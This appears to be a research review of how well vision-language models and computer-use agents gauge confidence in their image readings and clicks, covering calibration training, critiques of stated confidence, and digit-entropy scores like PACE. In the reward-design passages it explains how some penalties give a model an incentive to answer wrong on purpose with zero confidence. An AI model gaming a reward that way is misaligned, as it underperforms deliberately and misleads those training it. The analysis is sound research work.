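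Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, gave 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions that combined text with sound and images or video, and had the models rate their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. The share of wrong answers rated high confidence rose from 17.08% on intact material to 31.53% when the researchers damaged text, images and sound together. Most wrong answers were still rated low or medium, but errors became harder to spot from their ratings. Because all three types of input were damaged at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the image.

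When the comparison was limited to cases where the original answer was still defensible, the worst kind of visual damage lowered the models' accuracy by 11 points and people's by about 2. Images that had become impossible to answer from therefore do not fully explain the models' errors.

Kim and Moon (2026) ran the broadest test of recent models in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, which covered 27 open and 6 proprietary models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They showed each model three example questions at one level of image damage and asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They compared the predicted loss of accuracy with the actual loss. The tasks included reading text and reading values off charts, which are closer to an agent's work than naming dishes.

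In this part of the test, stated expectations did respond to the image. Of the 25 open models, 24 expected their accuracy to fall under blur and 23 expected it to fall when something covered part of the image. Most expected too large a fall, often down to zero, while their actual accuracy fell only to the level of guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The stronger proprietary models judged the effect of damage much better. Kim and Moon used a baseline that predicted each model's drop in accuracy from the average drop of the other open models. Across blur, compression, occlusion and noise, the errors in GPT-6.1 Terra's and Claude Sonnet 5.5's predictions were 2 and 3 points larger than the baseline's, compared with 15 points larger for the open models on average.

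A model can be quite good at lowering its stated confidence as the image gets worse and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. An agent about to type an invoice total needs to know whether it has misread that total.

No published study appears to have degraded screenshots step by step and recorded the confidence of the agent reading them. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents cope with interface noise, includes apps whose text and controls have shrunk, as they would at a different zoom setting. It tests robustness, so it would show whether agents fail on small text but not whether they are less confident when reading it. The food photographs are a poor substitute for screenshots, because a bowl of noodles is recognisable even in a tiny, smeared image. Qwen2-VL still named 92 of 100 dishes after the images lost 85% of their width and height, a reduction that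 would make the digits on an invoice unreadable.

In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur, occlusion and low contrast, and marked pixel by pixel which text remained reliable. A model should answer from the text that is still legible and abstain on the rest. This design suits agents better than assigning one severity level to the whole image, because on a real invoice the supplier's name may be clear and the total smudged.

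### Are people any better at knowing when they are wrong?

People are a useful reference point, though the available comparison uses a different task. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without forensic training, and four models, whether photographs of the kind used as evidence in civil disputes were real or AI-generated. The photographs showed things such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Both groups could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

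People were right in 64.8% of the cases they decided, and their accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at confidence 2 to 82% at confidence 7. The models were less accurate when they were more confident. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence 5 and 29% of the time at confidence 7, and Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy fell from 66% to 21% as its confidence increased. The models' average confidence ratings were between 6.4 and 6.8, compared with 5.18 for people. People chose "unsure" in 5.4% of cases, GPT-5.1 chose it in 9 of 1,400 cases, and the other three models never chose it.

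Tan and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.20 for people and between 0.32 and 0.54 for the models. These figures aren't directly comparable, because half of the images each person saw were synthetic, compared with six-sevenths of the models' images, and the models' only errors were calling synthetic images real. GPT-5.1's verdicts of "real" were right only about 20% of the time on this set, but would have been right about 60% of the time on a set with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. If the models' average confidence stayed the same on such a set, the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink to roughly 0.30 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash, slightly better than the people's 0.20. The unequal mix may also explain much of the decline in the models' accuracy at the top of the scale.

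Tan and colleagues also made a comparison that does not depend on the mix of real and synthetic images. They combined each verdict with its confidence into one score for how synthetic an image looked, then computed how often a synthetic image scored higher than a real one. This happened 81% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, 78% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.1, 69% for people and 61% for Qwen3-VL. By this measure, the replies of three of the four models distinguished synthetic from real images better than people's did, but the models tended not to use the lower part of the confidence scale or the "unsure" option. It remains open whether people are also better than models at doubting their reading of a blurred photograph, because this task was about authenticity and the photographs were not degraded step by step.

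### Which doubt follows which misreading

A model's stated doubt seems to track its misreading best when the whole image is obviously degraded and the model can decline to answer or comment on the image. Heavy blur led GPT-4 Vision to refuse, and nearly all of Kim and Moon's open models predicted lower performance under it. This is useful to an agent, which can take another picture if it knows the first is blurry. It doesn't help the agent find a single misread digit in an otherwise readable picture. In tests that required a numerical confidence for each answer, that confidence barely changed as the images got worse.

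A model's internal confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones even among equally difficult images. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence for this from experiments on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using simple tasks such as comparing the contrast or size of two shapes. Among trials of about the same difficulty, the model was more often right when its internal confidence was higher.

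Kim and Moon found a similar gap between internal and stated confidence in newer models. To isolate weaknesses particular to each model, they removed what the accuracy of other models would predict. Across 16 open models, the probability of the answers followed the model's own losses at lower resolution with an average correlation of 0.23, while stated predictions reached 0.13, with an interval that included zero. The contrast also appeared across 11 kinds of visual task in the two proprietary models that return token probabilities. For GPT-6 Luna, the correlation was 0.78 for the answer probability and −0.03 for the stated predictions. For GPT-6.1 Terra, it was 0.49 and −0.45. These are rough estimates because each is based on only 11 kinds of task. The average correlation for the open models is also modest, so the answer probability is a limited guide to where a model is weak.

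Neither kind of confidence was reliable when a small model was given an image it could hardly see. Ferdous recommends a separate check of image quality before the model answers. For low light, this check could simply measure brightness. Some researchers instead train the model with a penalty when its confidence does not fall on a damaged copy of the image, as in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Experiments that damage images can't show whether confidence falls when a model misreads a sharp, well-lit image.

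## Can a model be trained to doubt what it sees?

Training can make a vision-language model's stated confidence much more accurate on average. In the main experiment of this kind, small, badly overconfident open models learned to state confidence close to their actual success rates. Their stated confidence also went from ranking answers about as well as chance to ranking a right answer above a wrong one roughly three times in four. It is less clear that the improved confidence reflects what the model read in a particular image. Part of the improvement, and possibly most of it, seems to come from recognising which questions are hard. That would make an agent more careful with a bad scan but would not help it notice one misread digit on a clean invoice.

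### A reward for accurate confidence

Researchers usually train this skill with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same question, a program scores each reply, and the training makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. Normally a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so confidence plays no part. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that this ordinary training worsens the calibration of text models. They had the model state a confidence with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

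reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If a model reads an invoice total as 1,880 and states a confidence of 0.9, it earns 0.99 if the total is 1,880 and −0.81 if it is 1,830.

If a model is right a fraction p of the time, its average penalty under this rule is p(1 − p) + (confidence − p)², so it does best by stating its true success rate, p. A model that is right 80% of the time has an average penalty of 0.16 if it states 0.8, 0.20 if it states 1 and 0.25 if it states 0.5.

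The reward needs its accuracy term because a model could otherwise give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty also needs an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty is also lowest on average when the stated confidence matches the true success rate, but it has no upper limit and can make deliberate failure the better choice. For a question that the model gets right half the time, an honest attempt with a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average with the Brier penalty and −0.19 with the logarithmic one, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 with either.

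Damani and colleagues report that their reward substantially improved the calibration of text models on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of questions, with little loss of accuracy.

### Separate confidences for seeing and reasoning

Xiao and colleagues brought this reward to images in April 2026 with the method that they call VL-Calibration. Their complaint about a single confidence is that it doesn't reveal whether the model doubts the picture or its own reasoning. They also argue that a model's expectations from language can outweigh its visual doubt. Their training works like this:

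1. The model describes the image in one marked block, reasons in another and gives its answer. It then states two confidences from 0 to 10, one for the description and one for the reasoning.
2. A program rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1 and combines them with the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b).
3. The program applies the Brier penalty to the combined confidence, according to whether the answer was right.
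4. It applies another squared penalty to the visual confidence, measured against a stand-in for the missing label, which would record whether the model saw the image correctly.
5. When a reply scores below its group's average, the training pushes harder against the words of the description that had little support in the image.

The harmonic mean of the two confidences stays close to the lower one. Confidences of 0.3 in seeing and 0.9 in reasoning give a harmonic mean of 0.45 and a plain average of 0.6. If the model invents a detail and reasons flawlessly from it, confidences of 0 and 1 give a harmonic mean of 0 and a plain average of 0.5. In a comparison on the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model, the calibration error after training was 0.098 with the harmonic mean, 0.107 with the geometric mean, 0.121 with the lower confidence and 0.145 with the plain average. Xiao and colleagues attribute the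 weaker result with the lower confidence to the training signal reaching only one of the two confidences at a time.

However, the harmonic mean overstates the chance that both steps succeed. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of reading the image correctly and a 90% chance of reasoning correctly from a correct reading. Ignoring lucky answers from a wrong reading, it will be right about 27% of the time, but the harmonic mean is 45%. Training pulls the combined confidence towards the real success rate. If the visual confidence stays at 0.3, the reasoning confidence has to fall to about 0.25 for the combination to reach 0.27. The reasoning confidence may therefore not match the chance that the reasoning is sound.

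The stand-in label comes from the masking-and-entropy score, which is high when a description depends on the image and the model strongly favors particular words. During training, the program compares each description's score with the others in the same batch. A description with an average score gets a label of 0.5, and one a standard deviation above the average gets 0.73. Because the label is relative, about half of the descriptions in a batch would get labels below 0.5 even if the model had described every image correctly. The visual confidence learned from these labels can rank descriptions by how well supported they are, but it does not estimate how often the model sees correctly.

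The score needed both its entropy and masking parts. The model's entropy collapsed during training when the score used only entropy, and exploded when it used only masking. Computing the score adds about 12 seconds to a 100-second training step on the 4B model. The researchers estimated that using Gemini-3-pro-preview to judge each description instead would have cost $43,200 for one training run.

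Ordinary training penalizes every word of a bad reply equally. Xiao and colleagues increase the penalty by up to 10% for words in the description with low visual certainty and reduce it by up to 10% for those with high certainty.

They also weight the Brier penalty twice as heavily as accuracy, which brings back the incentive to fail on purpose. An honest attempt at a question that the model gets right 30% of the time then earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a combined confidence of 0 earns 0. Accuracy rose during training, so the models do not seem to have exploited this on a large scale.

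### Results on thirteen benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen3-VL family on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks. Most of these cover mathematics and geometry, and the rest cover logic, counting, school subjects and general knowledge. The averages were:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
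| 4B, strongest earlier method | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| 8B, untrained | 0.610 | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| 8B, strongest earlier method | 0.731 | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The text gives the untrained 8B model's calibration error as 0.204, which conflicts with the paper's table. The method also worked on a 30B model (AUROC 0.767, calibration error 0.082) and on a 4B model from another family, InternVL3.5.

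For the 4B model, most of the improvement comes from the strongest earlier method, the simpler single-confidence reward of Damani and colleagues, which cut the calibration error from 0.421 to 0.167. Splitting the confidence into visual and reasoning parts made almost no difference by itself (0.164). Adding the stand-in label lowered the error to 0.121, and adjusting the blame for individual words lowered it to 0.098. So asking a model for separate confidences achieves little unless training also teaches it when the visual one should be low.

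Calibration error also fell partly because the answers became more accurate. If the untrained 4B model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.94. With that same confidence and the trained model's accuracy, the calibration error would be about 0.21, half the original. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model's confidence estimates improved.

The counting benchmark is the closest to plain seeing. Training raised the 4B model's accuracy only from 92% to 93.5%, since there was little room to improve, but the AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.797. This is encouraging for agents, which also need to find rare errors among many correct readings. The calibration error on this benchmark got slightly worse, from 0.025 to 0.035.

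Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the confidence depends on the image by removing the pictures from a mathematics benchmark and keeping the questions. The untrained 4B model's average confidence fell only from 0.926 to 0.698. With single-confidence training it fell from 0.937 to 0.532, and with VL-Calibration from 0.834 to 0.218. They also labelled 1,000 responses by hand as visually correct or incorrect. The untrained model gave both groups high visual confidence, while the trained model gave the incorrect group much lower confidence.

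The researchers manually reviewed the trained model's wrong answers that still had a combined confidence above 0.40, the failures that matter most for agents. The most common cause was visual hallucination, in which the model confidently described something absent or misperceived.

### Training on noisy copies

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, gradually added noise to the parts of images that held critical information. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence hardly changed. Their remedy, published in March 2026, trains the model by pairing each original image with a copy that has noise in those regions.

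They work with internal confidence, so the model never states a number. At each word, the program takes the probabilities of the most likely candidates and averages their negative logarithms. The result is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability and its rivals have almost none. (In one passage, the researchers describe low values as the confident ones, but their reward makes sense only if high values mean confidence.) Besides points for accuracy and format, the reward has two parts:

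- a term that grows with the drop in confidence from the original image to the noisy copy
- the confidence on the original image, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong

Unlike the Brier penalty, the plus-or-minus term rewards extreme confidence. For a model that is right a share p of the time, the average reward is (2p − 1) × confidence, so the model does best with the highest possible confidence when p is 0.6 and the lowest when p is 0.4. This can teach a model to separate cases it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong, but it doesn't pull confidence towards 60% when the model is right 60% of the time.

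Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 selected questions and tested its confidence on a benchmark of competition mathematics problems with pictures. After training, its confidence fell much more when the images were damaged. On their logarithmic scale, noise lowered confidence by 0.32 before training and 1.39 afterwards, and covering part of the image lowered it by 0.24 before and 1.13 afterwards. Changing the viewpoint or turning parts of the image into a mosaic had slightly raised confidence before training, but lowered it by 1.29 and 0.86, respectively, afterwards.

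Calibration and ranking improved much less. On the original images, the calibration error went from 0.646 to 0.622 and the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.594. On noisy images, the AUROC went from 0.600 to 0.602. Training made the model less confident about noisy images as a group, but its confidence was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones on those images.

The paper's headline result is an average accuracy gain of 8.8% on four benchmarks, and training accounts for only part of it. The full system also samples eight answers per question and has a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, vote on and criticise them. On competition mathematics, training alone raised accuracy from 23.0% to 26.4%, the sampling system alone raised it to 38.0%, and the two together raised it to 42.4%.

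### The objection that the confidence ignores the model's own account

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct challenge to this line of work. The researchers asked whether a model's stated confidence depends on the description and reasoning it has just written. They tested the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration, along with several other confidence methods, and changed the model's text in three ways.

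The researchers replaced the model's description of the image, its reasoning or its answer with an alternative and measured how this changed the probabilities that the model gave to each confidence from 0 to 10. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and counted a divergence of at most 0.1 as practically no change. Swapping the image description made practically no difference in about 40% of cases for the untrained 4B model and in 82% to 90% after VL-Calibration, depending on the benchmark. Swapping the answer made practically no difference in 58% to 72% of cases before training and 78% to 89% after. They report that the other training methods, including the reward of Damani and colleagues, weakened this insensitivity to swaps without removing it.

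They also blocked each model's access to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its own description and reasoning while it generated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as more text was hidden, then rose again when all of it was hidden. At that point, confidence was slightly below its original level for the untrained models and slightly above it for the trained ones.

Finally, the researchers looked at phrases expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of the untrained 4B model's replies and 57.2% of the trained one's. The researchers cut each reply off just before the phrase and again at the end of the sentence that followed, and asked the model for its confidence at both points. Confidence changed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49.0% for the trained one, and neither model's confidence fell consistently. In one example, the untrained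 model expressed doubt six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

Yang and colleagues turned the first two experiments into trajectory-grounding scores, where "trajectory" means everything that the model writes before its confidence. Both scores can run from −1 to 1:

- TGS-self is the model's average confidence when it can see its own description and reasoning, minus its average confidence when the program hides them.
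- TGS-pair is the model's average confidence after a sound text minus its average confidence after the same text with one planted error. The error is in the image description, the reasoning or the answer, and the score averages the three.

For example, a planted error in a description might change "the total is 1,830" to "the total is 1,880" and leave the rest alone. The test set has 18,295 such pairs for each type of error, from ten benchmarks. A larger Qwen model wrote the sound versions with the correct answer in hand. The averages before and after VL-Calibration were:

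| | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

The negative TGS-self values are very small, and for the 4B model the 95% interval (−0.037 to 0.013) includes zero. Hiding the reasoning therefore barely raises the trained models' confidence and, more importantly, doesn't lower it. The fall in TGS-pair is also within the margin of error for the 4B model. Still, a TGS-pair of 0.053 means a planted error lowers confidence by about half a point on the 0 to 10 scale. The score was lowest for errors in the image description.

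### How strong is the objection?

The answer swaps are more troubling than the description swaps. Yang and colleagues asked for alternative descriptions that were still consistent with the image, so it is sensible for a model to be equally confident after either one. Changing the answer, however, should usually change the model's confidence.

The planted errors are a fairer test of descriptions, but the program left the reasoning and answer unchanged, so the text still ended in the correct answer. An untrained model with a single confidence could therefore reasonably stay confident. This does not apply to VL-Calibration, because the test used its visual confidence, which is supposed to fall when the description is false. Some planted errors may have been hard to notice, though. An independent model picked out the false description in 75.5% of a sample of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

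When its description is hidden, a model can still judge the answer by checking the image again. Its confidence may therefore depend on the image even if it is insensitive to the description. Xiao and colleagues found that confidence dropped sharply when they removed the images, which suggests that it depends on them at least partly.

Another possible explanation for the hesitation test's results is that, after "let me recheck", a model may find that it was right, in which case its confidence should go up. But the researchers took the second measurement after a single sentence, when the recheck had often barely begun.

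The trained confidence is still clearly useful. On the same ten benchmarks, it ranks answers with an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for the untrained models. (Yang and colleagues took these figures from the original evaluation and did not remeasure them.) An agent that handed over its least confident answers would avoid more errors with the trained model, even if that model's confidence came from rereading its own text.

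That advantage may not extend far beyond the kind of question used in training. Yang and colleagues also tested VL-Calibration on two broader sets, and training hardly improved how well the score ranked answers on either. On GQA, which asks about real-world images, AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.614 for the 4B model and from 0.610 to 0.600 for the 8B model. On MM-Vet, which mixes several visual skills, it rose from 0.695 to 0.707 for the 4B model and fell from 0.629 to 0.627 for the 8B model. Calibration error got worse on both sets for the 4B model and better on both for the 8B model. Xiao and colleagues, however, found AUROC gains on A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about pictures, from 0.584 to 0.695 for the 4B model and from 0.642 to 0.691 for the 8B model.

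Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested small models, mostly on mathematics. Their check on another model, InternVL3.5-8B, gave similarly low scores, but that model has a Qwen3 language component, so the check is not fully independent. None of the experiments covers a large commercial model or uses screenshots.

### Hard questions or bad readings?

A model can get most of the Brier reward without examining its own reading of the image. Suppose it attempts one question eight times and is right six times. If it states 0.75 every time, its average penalty is about 0.19. It can lower that penalty only by giving its right attempts higher confidence than its wrong ones. If the model learns the success rate for each kind of question, it will be well calibrated and have a good AUROC across a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that something like this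 explains their results.

The usual AUROC is not enough to show whether a model has learned to doubt what it sees. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten replies to each. Nine replies to the first question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. Only one reply to the second is right, and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 for the twenty replies together but 0.5 for each question separately. The score can identify the hard question, but it cannot help choose among the replies to either one.

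They then measured this in five text models on mathematics and science questions, using internal confidence averaged over the whole reply. For every model and all four ways of computing it, confidence was better at identifying the questions the model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong replies to the same question. For some combinations of model and method, it separated those replies no better than chance.

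Training with a Brier reward seems to have a similar effect in text agents. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7B agent to state at every step the probability that its attempt would succeed, with the final outcome as the label. In a simulated household, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent's confidence at the first step already predicted which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at separating failing from successful attempts at the same task, although some signal appeared in one other environment. On recorded runs from two environments, a simple predictor that used only the step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.787 and 0.855, compared with 0.681 and 0.722 for the trained confidence.

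Some evidence points the other way. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from a model's record on past questions. With difficulty held constant, the estimate still separated right from wrong attempts and did better than the model's stated confidence, though its lead shrank from 0.08 to 0.05. The paper measured difficulty by the share of three other models that solved the question, so a question that was hard only for the tested model would count as easy. The paper attributes part of the estimate's success to such questions.

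For a fixed question, the evidence from text models is mostly discouraging. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), models were about as confident in their own wrong answers as in the correct answer, and 0.044 more confident in them than in another model's wrong answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined the internal mechanism that produces stated confidence in a 3B text model, and concluded that it depends on the answer the model has committed to and hardly on whether that answer is true.

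*LookBack* (2026) used internal confidence to choose the best of 25 replies to a question about an image, then repeated the choice with the image removed. The two choices agreed in 36% to 64% of cases, compared with 4% by chance. So this confidence often reflects something in the text of the replies rather than a comparison with the image.

Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report how well the trained confidence separates right from wrong readings of the same image, so it is unclear how much of the rise in AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76 comes from recognising hard questions. My guess from the text experiments is more than half, but the evidence for this is weak.

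### What this means for an agent

An agent that reads 1,000 invoices might misread the total on 1% of 900 clean ones and 30% of 100 poor scans, making 9 and 30 errors. If its confidence is always 0.99 on a clean invoice and 0.70 on a poor scan, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.85, better than VL-Calibration achieved. If the agent hands over every poor scan, its errors would fall from 39 to 9.

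Those nine wrong payments have a confidence of 0.99, the same as the 891 correct ones, so no threshold can separate them. If the model's confidence were lowered on all clean invoices, a person would have to check 900 documents to find nine mistakes. For an agent that works mainly with clear screenshots, most errors could be of this kind.

Several newer methods try to tie a model's confidence more closely to the image or to the model's own account of its reasoning. *SAVOR* (2026) adds a training penalty when a phrase has high confidence but little visual support. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) trains a separate probe to give lower confidence when the model would have answered the same way without the real image. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that the model states about its reasoning. These methods could help when a model makes up a supplier's name instead of reading it.

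A misread digit is harder to detect because it does depend on the image. Suppose the model writes 1,880 because it misread a 3 in the invoice total as an 8. If the program hid the invoice, the model would write something else, so a measure of how much the image influences the answer would rate the misreading as well supported. The stand-in label in VL-Calibration has the same weakness, except when the model gives both digits substantial probability and its entropy is high.

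A more direct way to train this kind of doubt would be to use images with known contents, such as computer-generated invoices, and reward the model when its visual confidence matches whether it copied each amount correctly. Training could then compare right and wrong readings of equally clear invoices, so that the model couldn't judge its accuracy from the difficulty of the document. Even this would help only if the model's internal state differs between a correct reading and a confident misreading. There is reason to doubt that it always differs, because some Treasury agents returned the same wrong number in all three attempts.

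## Can a computer-use agent tell when its click will miss?

Many open models can tell to some extent, because their uncertainty about where to click tends to show in the probabilities of the coordinate digits they write and in their hidden states. On difficult screenshots, scores built from these signals rank a hit above a miss about 80% to 90% of the time. Asking the same models how sure they are works much worse, sometimes worse than chance. There is less evidence on commercial models, and the strongest result, for Google's Gemini, may reflect malformed replies more than the model's ability to predict its own misses.

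A click can miss because the model misread an icon or because it chose the right icon but clicked beside it (a grounding error). The studies below count both as misses, so a score that predicts misses well does not show which error is likely.

### A click as a string of digits

Many open agents write a click as text, such as "click(512, 742)", on a grid of about 1,000 steps in each direction. The application converts the grid position into pixels, so on a 3840×2160 display this click lands 1,966 pixels from the left edge and 1,603 from the top. If the model writes each digit as a separate token, six tokens determine where the click lands, and for each one the model assigns a probability to every possible digit.

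Grounding benchmarks give the agent a screenshot and an instruction, then score a single click. The click counts as a hit if it lands anywhere inside a box around the target. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks, often with tiny targets, from 23 professional programs, including Photoshop and AutoCAD. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 tasks from everyday phone, web and desktop screens.

The average token probability of an agent's reply is a poor guide to whether its click will hit. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, found that this probability was 0.94 for MAI-UI-8B, an open agent, on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it hit 49% of the targets, and 0.95 on ScreenSpot-v2, where it hit 94.5%. Confidence hardly changed while accuracy nearly doubled, so the agent looks well calibrated on the easier benchmark only because its accuracy there happens to be close to 0.95.

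One reason is that near-certain tokens around the click coordinates raise the average, as they did for the invoice total. If a reply has 30 tokens and the model gives 0.5 to each of the two hundreds digits, 0.8 to each of the other four digits and nearly 1 to the rest, the average is 0.94, although the model is uncertain about which part of the screen to click.

### Weighting each digit by its place

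Li and colleagues published a remedy, Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE), in September 2026. It uses only the digits of the coordinates and weights each one by how far an error there would move the click. An error of one in the units digit moves the click one step and usually leaves it inside the target, but the same error in the hundreds digit moves it 100 steps, or 384 pixels across a 4K display, and may put it on a different control.

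The software takes the entropy H at each digit, which is 0 when the model is certain and about 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely. It multiplies each entropy by the digit's place value, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. A minus sign makes higher scores mean more confidence. For one three-digit coordinate:

PACE = −(100 × H_hundreds + 10 × H_tens + 1 × H_units) / 111

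For a full click, the software adds up all six digits and divides by 222. This takes no training and no extra run.

Two clicks by EvoCUA-8B, another open agent, show the effect. Both are on screenshots of Stata, a statistics program. The entropies below omit the minus sign, so a higher value means more uncertainty. The values for the tens digit are calculated from the published averages.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Equal weights | Weighted by place |
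|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click that hit | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Click that missed | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

For the click that hit, the model was almost certain of the hundreds digit and gave the ten units digits nearly equal probability. The uncertainty about the units digit was harmless because those ten candidates span only nine units of the coordinate. For the click that missed, the model was certain of the units digit but very uncertain about the hundreds digit. Weighting the digits' uncertainties equally ranks the hit as the more uncertain click. Weighting them by place value correctly ranks the miss as more uncertain, with a score of 1.90 compared with (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 2.29) / 111 = 0.35 for the hit. When asked whether each click was correct, the model gave a probability of 0.98 both times.

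Li and colleagues present the weights as a heuristic, since entropy does not measure distance. A model that splits its probability equally between 4 and 5 in the hundreds digit has the same entropy as one that splits it equally between 1 and 9, although the second pair is much farther apart on the screen. This is especially a problem near multiples of 100. If the model gives equal probability to 499 and 501, which are two steps apart, it also gives equal probability to 4 and 5 in the hundreds digit, and PACE treats this harmless uncertainty as serious.

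The hundreds digit carries most of the information about whether a click will miss. Across the agents in the study, its entropy had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the tens digit and 0.65 for the units digit. Using only the hundreds digits of the click gives 0.847 on ScreenSpot-Pro, almost the same as the full formula's 0.851. The smaller digits matter once the click is in the right area. Among 619 tasks in which EvoCUA-8B's click and the target's centre shared the same hundreds digits, the tens digit was the best predictor (0.81) and the hundreds digit the worst (0.75).

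### How PACE compares with other scores

Li and colleagues compared PACE with twelve other scores on three open agents. These are some of the AUROCs on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| P(True) | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Average token probability, whole reply | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
| Entropy, whole reply | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
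| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Peak Sharpness Score | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.824 |
| Entropy of coordinate digits, equal weights | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

All three agents tended to rate their misses slightly higher than their hits, so their stated ratings are below chance. SafeGround's method, which uses the spread of sampled clicks, needs ten extra runs and still predicts misses less accurately than the digits of a single reply.

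The entropy of the coordinate digits alone, weighted equally, has an average AUROC 0.034 higher than the entropy of the whole reply. Weighting the digits by place value adds another 0.022, but the 95% interval for this small gain includes zero in two of the six comparisons across both benchmarks.

On ScreenSpot-v2, the easier benchmark, the weights help more but the scores are lower. PACE's AUROC is 0.80 for EvoCUA-8B, 0.78 for UGround-V1-7B and only 0.60 for MAI-UI-8B. MAI-UI-8B misses about one target in eighteen there, and its confidence in the digits does little to show which one. As with the misread digit on a clean invoice, a model can pick the wrong button and still have high confidence in every digit of its position.

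An agent could use PACE to decide when to withhold a click, or when to zoom in, as UI-Zoomer does with another score. Li and colleagues report that if EvoCUA-8B withholds the less confident half of its ScreenSpot-Pro clicks, it avoids 79% of its misses, and 81% of the remaining clicks hit. But EvoCUA-8B hits only 35% of targets on the whole benchmark, so it can't hit more than 70% in any half of the tasks. The 79% and 81% figures together imply an accuracy of about 55% before any clicks are withheld, so they must come from an easier subset.

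A filter in the method may explain this. The main analysis includes only clicks whose x and y coordinates both have exactly three digits. Unless an agent writes leading zeros, this excludes every click in the top or left tenth of the screen, where many programs keep their menus and toolbars. The AUROCs in the table probably have the same restriction.

PACE also depends on how a model writes positions. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which uses pixel positions that vary with image size, place weights made the score slightly worse than equal weights. CogAgent-9B merges several digits into one token, so the software can't score them separately. On a phone screen 2,100 pixels high, the screen's shape nearly fixes the thousands digit, and leaving that digit out raised the gain over equal weights from 0.020 to 0.061.

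PACE ranks clicks but does not give the probability that a click will hit, so getting one requires fitting a conversion on labelled clicks. All the agents tested are open models, and the evidence that place weights help a large model comes from one agent with 72 billion parameters. The tests covered only single clicks, so the effect on whole tasks is unknown. The twelve competing scores do not include a classifier trained on hidden states.

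### The Peak Sharpness Score

Neighbouring coordinates stand for neighbouring places on the screen. If a model picks 512, then 511 and 513 are nearly as good, so its scores for the candidate digits should fall off smoothly around its choice. The Peak Sharpness Score, proposed earlier by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, measures how well the model's output fits this pattern.

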